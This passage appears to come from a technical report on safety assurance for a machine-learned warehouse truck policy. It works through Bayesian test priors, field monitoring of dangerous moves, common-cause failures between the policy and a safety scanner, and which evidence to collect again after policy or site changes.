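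Assessors can instead state just part of their belief and assume the worst about the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did for quasi-perfect monitors. Suppose that before any road test the truck's assessors are 90% sure that the policy makes at most 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of their belief is on rates just above the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴. After t clean hours, the odds that the policy is within its limit are at least

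(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.0004 × t).

To reach 95%, the odds have to be 19 to 1, which takes about 1,900 hours instead of 6,000. If the assessors were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 7,400 hours, more than the zero-failure rule requires. If they were already 95% sure, they would need no test. The saving therefore comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify with evidence from simulation, earlier versions or analysis.

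Dong and colleagues produce part of that evidence for learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate what fraction of each region the model gets wrong, and weight the regions by how often they occur in use. This method uses more information than a test score, because a model may classify a test image correctly but fail on almost identical ones. The method still requires a good estimate of how often each region occurs.

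### Counting interventions in service

Some assumptions can be checked only after the machine enters service. The National Academies give the example of a detector for unfamiliar objects. Engineers can test it on objects they kept out of the training data, but nobody can confirm beforehand that these represent the unfamiliar objects it will encounter in service. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan for monitoring in the field, which includes checking the risk estimate they made at release.

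Collisions are too rare to provide a useful warning. If the policy's branch is at its share, the fleet of 100 trucks has one harmful collision in four years. Dangerous moves are much more frequent, at about 21 a month for a policy at its limit. The warehouse could investigate any month with 31 or more. A policy at its limit would cause a false alarm in about one month in 45. If its rate doubled, it would trigger an investigation in the first month about 96% of the time.

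Staff or a simulator have to separate these moves from the false trips, which may exceed 400 a month across the fleet, and the count still omits the moves that the scanner missed. If the count falls by half, the policy may have improved, or the scanner may be missing more moves, since retraining can lower its coverage.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related criticism of *disengagements*, the times a human safety driver takes over from a self-driving car. Easy roads produce few of them, and the usual relationship between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases. The warehouse should therefore also count dangerous moves without relying on the scanner, for example by reviewing a random sample of ceiling-camera footage.

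Disagreement between channels is another possible early warning. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor compares several learned perception models in an automated vehicle and excludes any that are inconsistent. A separate, non-AI perception path serves as a fallback. Developers can count these disagreements without knowing the right answer. But when every model misses the same person, they agree, so the count leaves out the shared errors that matter most.

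### Estimating the dependent fraction from incidents

Estimating the dependent fraction directly requires missed demands, which are by definition harmful collisions. Suppose the fleet makes 250 dangerous moves in a year and the scanner misses two of them from causes it shares with the policy. Those two collisions would be reason enough to stop the trucks, but they would still give only a rough estimate. The estimate is 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.9%. The policy's allowance is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at the lower end of that interval and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at the upper end, a fifteenfold difference.

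The engineers can learn more from occasions when a shared cause was present but nobody was in the way. ISO 21448 allows a team to split a rate of harm into the rate of a triggering condition and the probability of harm once that condition occurs. Suppose maintenance records show that dirt blinded both the policy's camera and the scanner ten times in a year across the fleet, for five minutes each time, which gives 50 minutes of blind driving. If a person crosses a truck's path about once every two hours, and a blind truck would hit them, the expected number of harmful collisions is 0.42 a year, or 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This one cause exceeds the branch's whole share of 5 × 10⁻⁷, although no collision has happened yet. A dirt sensor that stopped the truck within one minute would reduce the rate to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

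The estimate depends on inspectors noticing the dirt, so they have to record the condition of both channels after every incident, including those in which the scanner worked properly. A report of only "stop activated, no injury" gives no information about shared causes.

### What to test again after a change

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* describes the rule for unchanged software in IEC 61508. Applying this rule strictly would mean discarding all the evidence for the truck after every update. With the allocation, evidence can be discarded more selectively, because each piece supports a particular number.

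| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained policy | Rate of dangerous moves, and the stop's miss probability on the new policy's moves | Scanner breakdown rate |
| New scanner, filter or protective field | Miss probability, false trips, and breakdown rate if the hardware changed | Rate of dangerous moves, if the policy receives no signal from the scanner and its training did not depend on it |
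| New site, or new routes, clothing or lighting | Rate of dangerous moves, miss probability, false trips and shared causes | Breakdown rate, if dust, temperature and vibration are similar |

The weighting that Dong and colleagues use can give an early estimate of the rate of dangerous moves at a new site. Suppose the policy makes 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour in the aisles and 2 × 10⁻³ in loading bays. At a warehouse where trucks spend 10% of their time in the bays, the average is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the allowance. If they spend 30% of their time in the bays, the average is 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the allowance, so the engineers know before delivery that the policy is unsuitable. Even with a favourable estimate, they would still need to test the policy at the new site, because its bays may differ from the old ones.

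A different team from the one that trained the policy should collect the new evidence. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that decides for itself what data to collect, which makes it less likely that the training and test data share the same gap.

Frequent updates make it very hard to rely on field evidence. With a new policy every week, the fleet would complete about 9,600 hours on each version, enough for a 6,000-hour test of the rate of dangerous moves. But a version at its limit for dangerous moves would make only about five in that time. Even if the scanner caught all five, that would show only that its miss probability is below about 45%. Almost all the evidence for a miss probability of one in 1,000 would therefore have to come from replaying each new policy's dangerous moves against the scanner before release.
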